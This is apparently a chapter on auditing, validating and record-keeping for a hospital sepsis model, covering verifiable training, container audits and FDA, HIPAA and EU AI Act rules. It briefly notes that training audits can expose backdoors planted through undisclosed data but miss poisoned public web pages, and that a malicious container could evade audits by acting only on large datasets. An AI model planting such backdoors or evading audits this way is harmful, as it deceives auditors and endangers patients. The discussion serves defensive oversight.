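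A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so a single GPU of the same type would need about 20 minutes, and a home computer longer. The entire run would take that GPU more than three and a half years. Gensyn proposes dividing the work among many volunteers. But if 1,000 people each check one step, they cover only 1.2% of the run, and one unchecked step is enough to hide a change. The guarantee covers the whole model only if people the auditor trusts have checked every step.

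The training was also slow. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model on machines with eight GPUs each.

| Machines | PyTorch (tokens per second) | Open-1B's software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

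Donaghy and colleagues summarize this as about five times slower, the figure for the six machines they used. That figure is favorable in three ways. It leaves out the hashing, which takes about 6 seconds per step and raises the slowdown on six machines to 6.7 times. It compares 8-bit arithmetic in Open-1B with 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch; with 16 bits in both, the slowdown is 8.8 times. And the gap narrows as machines are added partly because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch more than Open-1B. But the team expects to remove nearly all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

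Because training was so slow, Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the comparable model OLMo 2 1B was trained on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. The 8-bit arithmetic also seems to have reduced quality somewhat, since the PyTorch version predicted its training text slightly better after the same amount of data.

RepOps is proprietary, which weakens the audit. Every volunteer repeats the training with Gensyn's library, so an error or a hidden feature in it would produce the same wrong bits each time, however many volunteers take part. Matching hashes from an independently written program would be much stronger evidence. Badash and colleagues' work on imitating GPU multiplication suggests that someone could write such a program, at least for part of the calculation.

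An auditor can be certain which 332 million documents were in the data mix, but would still have to find out what biases they contain. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit, though it does not remove a model's biases, lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. The audit can reveal a backdoor that someone added with undisclosed data, but it would miss a doctored web page that was already in the public data.

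The sepsis model is so small that a fivefold slowdown would hardly matter. Training would take ten hours instead of two, four times a year. But the hospital probably does not need results that match on every kind of chip. Its auditor can rent the same GPU model and use PyTorch's deterministic settings, which slow training far less. The hospital would find it harder to publish its training data, as Open-1B did.

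### When the auditor may not see the patients' data

A hospital cannot give its January extract to a thousand volunteers, and may not be able to give it to even one auditor. The auditor can still read most of the audit records, since hashes, settings and approvals contain no patient details. For a fresh test, the auditor can use data on patients from another hospital. Repeating the training requires the extract itself, so the auditor's program has to run where the extract is kept.

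Medical researchers already work this way with a system called the Personal Health Train. A researcher packs an analysis into a container, the "train", and sends it to hospitals in turn. Each hospital runs the container on its own patients' records and releases only the results. This reverses the question of trust, because the hospital has to run an outsider's code next to those records.

Welten, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA-4-PHT*, built a pipeline that audits such containers before any hospital runs them. It works on the container in three forms:

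1. It scans the source code for dangerous commands, outdated libraries and passwords, and checks it against rules that the operator can set.
2. It builds the image and compares the software inside with a database of known flaws.
3. It runs the container on synthetic or sample data and measures processor use, memory, network traffic and changes to the container's contents.

The pipeline then compares the findings with thresholds, recommends whether to accept the container and writes a report. A person makes the final decision.

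Welten and colleagues tested the pipeline with six planted problems, including a database command open to tampering, a private key in the code and a program that contacted outside servers. The pipeline found all six and measured 14.7 kilobytes of outgoing data in the last case. Each problem was a well-known type that matched one of the pipeline's tools, so the test shows that the tools work but not how many subtler problems they would miss.

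They also audited five containers from their own earlier studies. The images had 106 critical flaws in total, with up to 35 in one container. The code scan produced findings for only one of the five, and the searches for passwords and outdated libraries found nothing. Most of the risk therefore came from the base images, which the researchers had not written. It is unclear how much of this risk was real, because the pipeline does not filter out flaws that an attacker could never use, and the researchers describe their acceptance thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

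A malicious container could also appear harmless during the audit. For example, it might send data out only if it finds more than 10,000 patients, which would never happen with a small sample. The traffic measurements would not reliably catch this once the container is in use either, because its legitimate database queries also count as network traffic. Welten and colleagues suggest that running the container in a sandbox without outside connections may be more effective, and the hospital should do this whatever the audit finds.

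PASTA-4-PHT protects the hospital from the visiting code. It assumes the hospital is honest, and Welten and colleagues did not check whether a hospital could tamper with a container. In the sepsis inquiry, the hospital is under examination, and because it controls the machine, it could give the auditor's container a cleaned-up extract instead of the one from January.

The hash that the hospital deposited in January solves part of this problem. The auditor's container can first hash the extract and stop if the result differs from the deposited hash. Otherwise, it can repeat the training, compare the new model's hash with the recorded one, and send back only "match" or "no match" and a few totals that reveal nothing about individual patients. Because the hospital's administrators could still alter the container's answer, the auditor should be present for the run or insist on a machine that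 a third party controls. If the hospital never deposited the hash, the auditor can show that some extract produces the January model, but not that it is the one the hospital took from its records in January.

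## The records that health care rules require

None of the main health care rules would have made the hospital deposit that hash in January. They do require many other records, depending on the country and on who made the model. A company that sells a sepsis model as a medical device must keep far more records than a hospital that builds one for its own wards.

Some rules cover how a model was developed, including its training data, tests and approvals, and others cover its use, such as the scores it gave and who saw them. A company could keep complete records of a model's development and still have no log of the scores it gave.

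### The FDA's audit-trail clause

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has a rule on electronic records that dates from 1997. It was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to *Part 11* (1997) in eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The rule sets the criteria the FDA uses to judge whether electronic records and signatures are trustworthy (eCFR, *§ 11.1 Scope*).

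The audit-trail clause, 11.10(e), requires a secure, computer-generated and time-stamped trail of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Changes must leave the earlier information visible. Companies must let the FDA review and copy the trail, and they must keep it at least as long as the record itself, since Part 11 sets no number of years of its own.

Part 11 applies mainly to records that another FDA rule already requires. *FDA 21 CFR Part 11 Audit Trails*, a guide from the software vendor SimplerQMS, describes its scope similarly. Part 11 covers a drug company's trial data and a device maker's design file, but it does not cover a hospital's ordinary patient records merely because they are electronic.

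Two Airflow features could conflict with this clause if a company relies on Airflow for its design records. The event log hides the old values of variables such as the alert threshold, and clearing a run can replace the commit recorded for that run.

The clause does not require a reason for each change, although the reason is often what an investigator most wants to know. Part 11 requires electronic signatures to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. An orchestrator that records only that an account clicked "approve" may not provide all of these.

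The FDA has also enforced the clause less strictly than its wording suggests. In guidance from 2003, it said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but it still expected companies to follow any underlying rule about dates, the order of events and keeping earlier entries readable.

### Design files, component lists and access logs

The FDA's revised quality system rule for device makers, Part 820, took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management in medical devices. The standard requires a manufacturer to keep a design and development file for each type of device, with evidence that the design meets its requirements and records of any design changes. The manufacturer defines the device's lifetime and must keep its records for that long, and for at least two years after releasing the device.

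For the sepsis model, the file would contain the requirement to catch 80% of cases, the test report, and the approval. But the 2016 standard covers all kinds of devices, from syringes to scanners, and does not mention random seeds, training extracts, or container images, so the company has to decide how much of the model's lineage it needs as evidence.

Device makers must also list the software components in any device that can connect to the internet. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required this list, called a software bill of materials, since March 2023. The list must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and the company gives it to the FDA when applying to sell the device. The section sets no retention period, but it would be sensible for the company to keep each version with the design file.

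The list describes the product the hospital receives. If the company trains the model with PyTorch but the ward server runs it with another library, the list need not include PyTorch. A complete list could therefore help the hospital find a vulnerable library on its server without helping anyone repeat the training.

The hospital has its own duties under the security rule of HIPAA, the US law on health information. The rule covers insurers, most health care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It requires all of them to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. This requirement applies to the ward server and the store with the January extract, regardless of who built the model.

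HIPAA's audit-control clause does not specify which events to record or how long to keep the records. Another clause requires organizations to keep their security policies and certain other documentation for six years, and hospitals often apply the same period to access logs to be safe. An access log can show that the ward server read the March patient's laboratory results at 20:00, but it may not show which model used them or what score the patient got.

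### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on "providers", who develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name. "Deployers", such as hospitals, use the system. The documentation and logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so a sepsis model on the market would almost certainly be high-risk.

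None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), in force since July 27, moved the date for medical devices to August 2, 2028. For systems with high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date is December 2, 2027. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will supervise the rules.

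artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* sets out the technical documentation that providers will need. For the sepsis model, the main items would be:

- the steps and methods of development, including any use of pre-trained models
- the training data, with their origin, selection, labeling and cleaning
- the computing resources for training and the relevant software versions
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
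- relevant changes during the system's lifetime

An orchestrated pipeline produces much of this. But the annex requires only a description of the data, not a copy or a hash. A company could write that it trained its model on 58,000 admissions, converted temperatures to one unit and removed implausible laboratory values. An investigator could not tell from that description whether the cleaning step deleted every lactate value above 15.

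Under the amended Act, smaller companies will be able to provide the same elements on a simplified form, which the European Commission has yet to establish. "Small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to meet the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business, will also be able to use it.

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service, according to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The same period applies to documents about the quality management system, any decisions by the independent assessors, and the declaration that the product complies with EU law. The article does not list the training data among the records to be kept. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* confirms that this duty starts on the same delayed dates.

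### Logs of the model in use

The Act treats logs separately from documentation. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation in use.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record, for example, when each use started and ended. For a sepsis model, the provider has to work out what to log from the article's general purposes. A log that contained only server restarts would be hard to defend, since nobody could use it to find missed cases. But the article does not expressly require the log to include the patient's inputs, the score or the hash of the model file.

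*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. The duty falls on the hospital if the logs stay on its server, but it may fall mostly on the supplier if the supplier runs the model remotely. A contract should state which logs each side keeps, because logs are most likely to be lost when each side believes the other is keeping them.

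A six-month retention period could also end before the inquiry opens. If the score dates from March 10 and the inquiry opens on September 15, a hospital that deleted its logs at exactly six months would have lost the entry five days earlier. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and patients can complain about care long after six months, so the minimum is probably too short for this model. Data protection law can also override the period, which matters here because the logs contain patients' medical details.

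### How the Act fits the medical device rules

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, already requires a company selling the sepsis model in the EU to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years (fifteen for implants) after it puts the last device of that design on the market. If the company sells the software until 2030, it must keep the documentation until at least 2040.

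The AI Act will add to this file, but manufacturers will draw up only one set of technical documentation. The assessment under the device rules will also cover the Act's requirements. Notified bodies (independent assessors) that already assess medical devices can also assess compliance with the Act if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under it by January 28, 2028.

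The amendments may also reduce the new duties before they take effect. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does. The Commission can then limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including those on technical documentation, logging capabilities and the provider's retention periods. The hospital's duty to keep logs would remain even if the provider's duties were reduced, because it is in Article 26.

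A Commission proposal from December 2025, still pending, would go further and make the device rules the primary framework for AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports similar demands at a conference in Barcelona. A company planning its records now could reasonably start with the device file and add the Annex IV items, since it will need the device file whether or not the proposal is adopted.

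A model already on the market before the high-risk duties begin in August 2028 must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterward. This exemption would cover the company's sepsis model if the company first sells it in 2027, though quarterly retraining might count as a significant change, depending on how the rules treat modifications to a model. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a model sold to public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

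### The UK recommendations

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* on September 10, 2026. Its recommendations for a future regulatory framework fall under three headings: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that people want accountability to remain clear and concerns to lead to action.

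These recommendations do not oblige the hospital or a supplier to keep records. A duty would have to come from legislation or from a regulator using its existing powers. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 remain the main device law in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. Regulators would find it difficult to oversee a product throughout its life without records of its changes and use, so a UK hospital has reason to keep these records before any new rule requires them.

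### When the hospital makes its own tool

The invented hospital built its model itself and doesn't sell it, so many of the duties above may not apply. In the United States, the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support included, among its examples of medical devices, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. But the FDA's rules mainly address companies that market devices, and it is less clear what they require of a hospital that writes software for its own wards.

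If the FDA's device rules do not apply to the hospital, Part 820 does not require a design file, so there is no such file for Part 11 to cover. HIPAA and the rules on medical records still apply. Hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, must keep medical records for at least five years. The hospital could write each alert, with its score and model version, into the patient's record, where it would be kept much longer than in an ordinary server log.

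The EU has an exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The hospital must have a suitable quality management system and must explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The second condition could be hard to meet for a sepsis model, since companies sell them. The hospital must also document the design, manufacturing process and performance in enough detail for an authority to check that the device meets the general safety requirements. The exemption doesn't set a retention period for this documentation, though national law may.

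Such a tool also probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class for medical devices, because it does not need an assessment by a notified body. However, the Act's Annex III list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital that used its sepsis score to decide whom to treat first in the emergency department could come under the high-risk rules in December 2027. The hospital would then be both provider and deployer, and would need the ten-year documentation as well as the logs.

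The table shows how long different records of the sepsis model would have to be kept if the January model went into use on January 20, 2026, the score dated from March 10, and each rule applied to whoever made or used the model.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Earliest deletion in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device design file | Manufacturer | Device lifetime, and at least two years after release | January 2028 |
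| Part 11 audit trail | Whoever keeps the underlying record | As long as that record | January 2028 for the design file |
| HIPAA activity log | Hospital, and contractors with patient data | No stated period | No date |
| US patient record | Hospital in Medicare | Five years | March 2031 |
| EU device documentation | Manufacturer | Ten years after the last sale of the design | January 2036 |
| AI Act documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service | January 2036, had the duty applied |
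| AI Act logs | Provider and hospital, for the logs each controls | Six months | September 10, 2026, had the duty applied |

The records of how the company made the model would last years longer than the logs of the model's use. An investigator in 2030 might have the full test report for the January model but no way to tell whether that model produced the score.

### Documented or repeatable

None of these rules requires a company to be able to train the same model again. Part 11 protects whatever records exist, Part 820 requires evidence that the design meets its requirements, and Annex IV requires a description of the training. A company that did not record the random seed it used to train a neural network could still satisfy all three if its documentation were otherwise accurate and the finished model passed its tests.

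The wording of the EU's device regulation comes closest to requiring reproducibility. It requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use, which concerns the device in operation. A model that scored the same patient's readings 0.24 at one moment and 0.33 the next might breach this requirement. A company could still get different models from two training runs without breaching it, as long as it sold only one of them and that one behaved consistently.

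ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate a production process if they cannot check its output afterward, and to show that the process consistently achieves the planned results. A stricter reading of the standard could treat quarterly retraining as a production process, but a company can test each new model before release. Even if the validation rule applied, the "planned result" would normally be a level of performance, which retrained models with AUCs of 0.812 and 0.822 could both meet.

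The AI Act lets notified bodies check more than a written description when they assess a system. Where they need it for their task, they can have full access to the training and test data, and they can ask for further tests. If other reasonable checks have failed, they can also request access to the model and its parameters. The Act's ten-year retention duty doesn't list training data, but a company that has deleted its January extract may struggle to answer a request for that data. Companies therefore have a practical reason to keep their inputs, at least until the assessment is over.

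Banks have faced similar expectations for longer. In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank supervisors asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers challenge them. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. Banks were also to plan for outside suppliers withdrawing their models, and the hospital could do the same for its remote language model. The guidance went further than most health care rules by including independent challenge within the organization, but like those rules, it did not require training to be repeatable.

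Lawmakers have reasons to stop there. A duty to reproduce training would press hospitals to keep patient data for as long as the model's documentation, and a supplier that fine-tunes another company's language model could not meet it. A narrower duty to keep the exact model file and a log that connects each score to it would be much less of a burden. It would let an inquiry recalculate the March score, but no rule above states it in those terms.

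### From legal requirement to pipeline record

The next table matches each requirement to something the sepsis pipeline can produce. "Company" means a manufacturer that sells the model, and "hospital" means the invented hospital with its own tool.

| Requirement | Whom it binds | Pipeline record | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 audit trail | Company; hospital only if an FDA rule requires the underlying record | Event log in a protected store, plus Git history | An account name does not prove who acted or whether that person read the test report |
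| Part 820 design file | Company; unclear for the hospital | Manifest, test report, registry entry and approval | No explicit duty to keep the training extract or the seed |
| Software component list | Company, for a connected device | List of the software in the ward server's image | Leaves out training software, data and the GPU |
| HIPAA audit controls | Hospital in both cases, and any company that handles its patient data | Access logs for the data store and ward server | No link from a score to a model version |
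| EU in-house device documentation | Hospital | Design description, cleaning code and performance report | No stated retention period |
| AI Act documentation, from August 2028 for devices | Company; hospital only if its own tool is high-risk | Lineage, data description and signed test reports | An accurate description may not be enough for a rerun |
| AI Act logs, from August 2028 for devices | Company and its customers; hospital's own tool only if high-risk | Prediction log with inputs, score, model hash and image digest | The Act does not prescribe these fields, and six months may be too short |

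In September 2026, a US hospital that kept only the records the law clearly required for its own tool could probably tell who had opened the March patient's data, but it might not be able to tell which version of the model gave the score. The hospital would need the prediction log whether or not the law required it.

Airflow's event log alone does not justify ticking off "audit trail" on a compliance checklist, because administrators can edit or delete it. A better test is to take one real score from six months ago and try to trace it to the model file, the training data and the approval. A team can do this in an afternoon and may find gaps in its records before an investigator does.

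### A records system for clinical trial reports

Drug companies use SAS, a statistical program, to produce many of the tables they send to the FDA. In *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems*, Yan (2026) describes a drug company's library of 558 SAS components, which had grown over about 15 years to nearly 373,000 lines of code. Changing the code would have meant validating it again, so Yan built a layer around it that could run the components unchanged.

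The new layer writes an audit entry for every step, with the time, the user, the type of event, the status and any comments. For each run it also saves a manifest with the settings, the component versions, details of the SAS session, and hashes of the input and output files.

The project also offered replacements for some of the old components. Yan tested these by using both systems to produce 14 types of report from a late-stage drug trial and comparing the tables cell by cell. The target was for at least 80% of cells to match in 11 of the 14 reports. Eight reached 80% at first, and 11 did after 72 fixes. The average was 82.7%, and the best report reached 99.2%.

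A threshold of 80% is low for this kind of work because it allows 100 cells to differ in a table of 500. Yan attributes the three lowest scores, between 44.9% and 65.2%, to tables that arrange the treatments differently, and reports that the calculated values were correct. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot distinguish a moved number from a wrong one, so it is weak evidence that the two systems agree. Validators would still have to account for every mismatch.

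On public trial data, Yan checked the new system's output against published figures, saved it as a reference, and compared later runs with that reference. All 4,764 cells in five reports matched. This shows that the new system repeats its own results, but it provides little evidence about whether the old system would have produced the same tables. Across both tests, 19 of the 365 connections between old and new components went through a full comparison, and the rest had only structural checks.

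Yan designed the audit trail and manifest to support Part 11, but the system has not gone through formal qualification. Drug companies expect this set of documented tests of installation, operation and performance before regulated use. The audit entries accumulate in a SAS dataset, so whether the trail is "secure", as the clause requires, depends on who can edit that dataset. The case comes from one company and one author, and the company's version of the code is not public.

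The system also had an easier task than the sepsis pipeline. Its reports come from fixed statistical formulas, so a manifest of data, settings and software identifies nearly everything that affects them. For a neural network, the manifest would also have to include the seeds, the GPU model and the driver version, none of which Part 11 mentions.

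## Validating and changing a medical model under health care rules

Validation is documented evidence that a system or model does what its intended use requires. The formal tests that Yan's reporting system still lacked are one form of it. A company that sells a sepsis model has to validate it, because nurses act on its alerts. The company also has to validate the software that builds and tests the model, because a fault there could affect every new version.

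Evidence that the pipeline software works cannot replace evidence that the model performs well, or vice versa. An orchestrator that passes all its tests will still train a useless model if the patients in its data are mislabeled, and a good test report is little use if the orchestrator attached it to the wrong model file.

Machine learning engineers use a "validation set" to choose between candidate models. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls the data in that set "tuning data" and keeps the word "validation" for its regulatory meaning.

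### Rules for the model and rules for the tools

| Rule | The sepsis model | The orchestrator and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Requires validation of the device's design | Requires validation for the intended use |
| IEC 62304 | Covers how the company develops and maintains the software, but not validation of the finished device | Requires control of tools that could affect the device software |
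| FDA guidance on software validation (2002) | Covers it | A newer guidance replaces this part |
| FDA guidance on computer software assurance (2026) | Excludes it | Covers tools for production or quality management |

IEC 62304 is an international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sorts software into three safety classes by the harm a failure could cause: none, non-serious injury, or death or serious injury. Unless something outside the software reduces the risk, a sepsis model would probably be in the highest class, which requires the company to document the software's design and testing in the most detail.

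The standard also covers components not developed under its rules, such as PyTorch on the ward server. The company has to specify what it needs from each component and review the published list of known faults. But the standard has no specific rules for training data or for a trained model's accuracy. A company could follow it closely and still sell a model that misses half of all sepsis cases, which is why the design validation under ISO 13485 matters.

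### Validating an orchestrator

In *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the FDA asks companies to match the amount of testing to the risk when they validate tools. The current version dates from February 3, 2026.

The company first writes down what it uses the software for. Email and general backup systems need no validation under these rules. An orchestrator that tests each new model and stores the approval fits the FDA's description of software used directly in production or quality management, because it automates testing and maintains a quality record.

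The company then identifies the reasonably foreseeable failures of each function, including unlikely ones. A function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA gives the example of a factory system that orders and delivers materials. A mix-up is a high process risk if the system also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person checks them.

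The orchestrator's functions might divide like this:

| Function | Foreseeable failure | Process risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the quarterly run | It starts a day late | Low, because staff would notice | Schedule a trial run and see whether it starts |
| Reusing saved outputs | An old model gets a new date | High | Change one patient's record behind the same file address and check that training runs again |
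| Blocking a model that fails its test | The model reaches the wards | High if nobody else reads the report | Submit a model that misses the pass mark by one case |
| Recording approvals | The entry shows the wrong account | Usually not high | Approve from two accounts and compare the entries |

The team might write step-by-step tests with expected results for the high-risk functions. An experienced tester could try to make the other functions fail. The FDA accepts both methods and does not reserve either for one level of risk.

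Suppose the caching test fails because a developer switched on caching for the whole run. The team adds a hash of the data to the step's parameters, repeats the test and gets a newly trained model. The record should contain the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, the failure and how the team resolved it, a conclusion, and the tester's name and the date. The FDA prefers digital logs to screenshots, but the team should copy the logs out of the orchestrator's database because its administrators can edit that database.

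For commercial software, the company can start from the supplier's validation work and, for some low-risk functions, may need nothing more. An open-source orchestrator such as Airflow or Kubeflow may have no supplier to audit. The company could review the project's public tests and bug reports instead, but it would still have to test its own settings.

ISO 13485 requires validation before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. A version number alone is a poor guide to how much validation to repeat. Airflow 3.3, for example, changes how reruns work and how runs are marked as successful. Both changes could affect the company's evidence, so the company should test them before upgrading the installation it uses for real models.

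A small reference pipeline with invented patient data makes it practical to retest after each upgrade. The team runs the pipeline on a copy of the installation, repeats the high-risk tests and compares the results with saved ones. If this takes an hour in total, the team can repeat it after every security patch. Kubeflow supports each release for about six months, so a company would have to upgrade and retest roughly twice a year anyway.

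### Changes that the FDA reviews in advance

A retrained sepsis model is a changed medical device. In the United States, a company generally has to submit a new application if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every quarter could therefore need four applications a year, which would be impractical. To avoid them, it might leave an aging model in use.

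A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to a device without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The company describes the changes and their tests in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 version in August 2025. Under both versions, a plan covers the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the current guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

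For a company that sells a model like the hospital's and retrains it every quarter, the plan might contain the following:

| Part | Content for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on newer patients every January, April, July and October; the inputs, network design, alert threshold of 0.30 and intended use stay the same |
| Modification protocol: data | Rules for selecting, labeling and cleaning the new patients' records |
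| Modification protocol: retraining | One training run per quarter, with a seed chosen beforehand |
| Modification protocol: evaluation | On a locked test set, the model must catch at least 1,185 of 1,500 sepsis cases (79%), and at least 18% of its alerts must be correct |
| Modification protocol: updates | Approval, notice to hospitals, monitoring and rollback |
| Impact assessment | Benefits of newer data, the risk of missed cases or too many alerts, and how the tests limit that risk |

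Adding a new blood test as an input, or using the model for children, would fall outside this plan.

The pass mark does not depend on the previous model's result. If each model only had to come within one percentage point of the last, the score could fall four points over four retrainings without any model failing. Similarly, the law requires another company seeking clearance by comparing its device with this one to use the version from before any changes under the plan.

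A pass mark of 79% also rejects some good models. On a freshly drawn test set, a model whose true detection rate is 80% of cases would fail about 16% of the time, while one whose true rate is only 77% would pass about 4% of the time. Lowering the mark to 77% would pass nearly all the good models, but also about half of the 77% models. The company has to choose between these errors before it sees any results.

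### A locked test set, a failed run and a rollback

The test set is locked, meaning developers cannot see it or train on it. The FDA says test data should be independent of the training and tuning data and should generally come from several other sites. The company could use 500 sepsis cases from each of three hospitals that supplied no training data, plus enough patients without sepsis to measure false alerts.

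In April, the new model catches 1,158 cases, or 77.2%. The pipeline blocks it, and the January model stays in use. The FDA lists failure to meet preset performance criteria as a possible deviation from a plan, but it also says a company may choose not to make a planned change. The sensible reading is that the company may keep the January model, but releasing the April model would be a deviation. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the company could not legally sell it.

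The plan allows one run and fixes the seed beforehand so that the team can't keep retraining with new seeds until a model passes. If each attempt by a 77% model had an independent 4% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one pass. The real chance would be lower because all the attempts use the same test patients, but repeated attempts would still weaken the test.

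Suppose the engineers then find that one hospital started reporting lactate in a different unit, and that the cleaning step deleted most of that hospital's lactate values as implausibly high. If the plan's data rules cover unit conversion, the company can correct the error, document it and retrain the model. Otherwise, the new cleaning rule is outside the plan, and the company must determine whether it needs a new application.

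The July model catches 1,196 cases and goes into use. By September, one customer hospital has confirmed 100 new sepsis cases, of which the model caught 68. A model with 80% sensitivity would usually catch between 72 and 88, so the company investigates and finds that the hospital has replaced its lactate analyzer. The locked test set predates the new analyzer, so the July test could not have revealed the problem.

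The January model also uses lactate, so going back to it may not be safe. The company first runs the same 100 patients' readings through it. If it catches 79, the company can restore it along with the model's own feature code, threshold and container image. Restoring only the model file could give the old model inputs it was never trained on.

The plan should specify what result triggers a rollback, who decides, and how hospitals will hear of it. Otherwise, while patients are at risk, the company might have to ask the FDA whether the rollback is consistent with the plan. The plan should also describe how to add newer cases to the test set, because a fixed test set gradually stops resembling current patients.

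Hospitals can learn about a plan before they buy the device. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, and that manufacturers tell users in the labeling that updates may change how the device performs. A nurse who is used to a certain ratio of false to correct alerts needs to know when that ratio changes.

A companion guidance covers the life cycle of AI-enabled devices from design to monitoring. It was still a draft in July 2025, when *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (Nichols, 2025) compared the two documents. Both are recommendations, but a draft is open to comment and is not yet the FDA's final advice.

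None of this fits the invented hospital well, since it built its model for its own wards and has no regulatory application to attach a plan to. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants these models to be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Until such a framework exists, the hospital can write the same kind of plan and have a committee outside the data science team approve it.

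### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028, requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

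Planned retraining can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as it can under an FDA plan. The Act expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The sepsis model does not learn on the ward, because the company trains each version separately. But the general definition also excludes planned changes, so quarterly retraining should avoid a new assessment too if the documentation describes it well enough.

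The AI Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. It has no equivalent of the FDA's three-part plan, although a company could reasonably use the same document for both. Under the EU's separate medical device regulation, the notified body must approve changes to a device it has assessed if they could affect safety or performance. A change may need that approval even if it is not a substantial modification under the AI Act.

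If a hospital buys a high-risk model and retrains it on its own patients' data, the EU AI Act treats the hospital as the model's new provider when the change is substantial. The hospital then takes on the duties of the company that supplied the model. Adjusting a setting within limits that the company planned for should not have this effect.

### Annex 22 and models that stay the same

European regulators have proposed much stricter limits for AI in drug factories. *Annex 22*, a draft from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, the international network of medicines inspectorates, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers models with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects vials. It is one of the few regulatory texts that make determinism a condition of use, though it does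 not cover clinical models such as one that predicts sepsis on a ward.

The draft allows only static models with deterministic output in these critical uses. A static model's parameters are frozen, so it does not learn while in use. Deterministic output means that identical inputs give identical outputs. The draft says that models that keep learning, models with probabilistic output, generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical tasks. They may be used for less critical tasks if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

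These conditions apply to the finished model. A manufacturer could train a vial inspection model with nondeterministic software and still comply, provided the frozen model gives consistent outputs. It could also retrain the model every quarter, but it would have to document and evaluate each new version as a change and fully justify any decision not to retest.

The testing rules are stricter than the usual practice in machine learning:

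- The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often its human inspectors make mistakes.
- An expert in the process approves the pass marks before testing starts.
- Developers must never have had access to test data split from the same pool as the training data, and the manufacturer records how many times it has used the test data.
- If someone who may have seen the test data has to help with training, a colleague who has not must work alongside.
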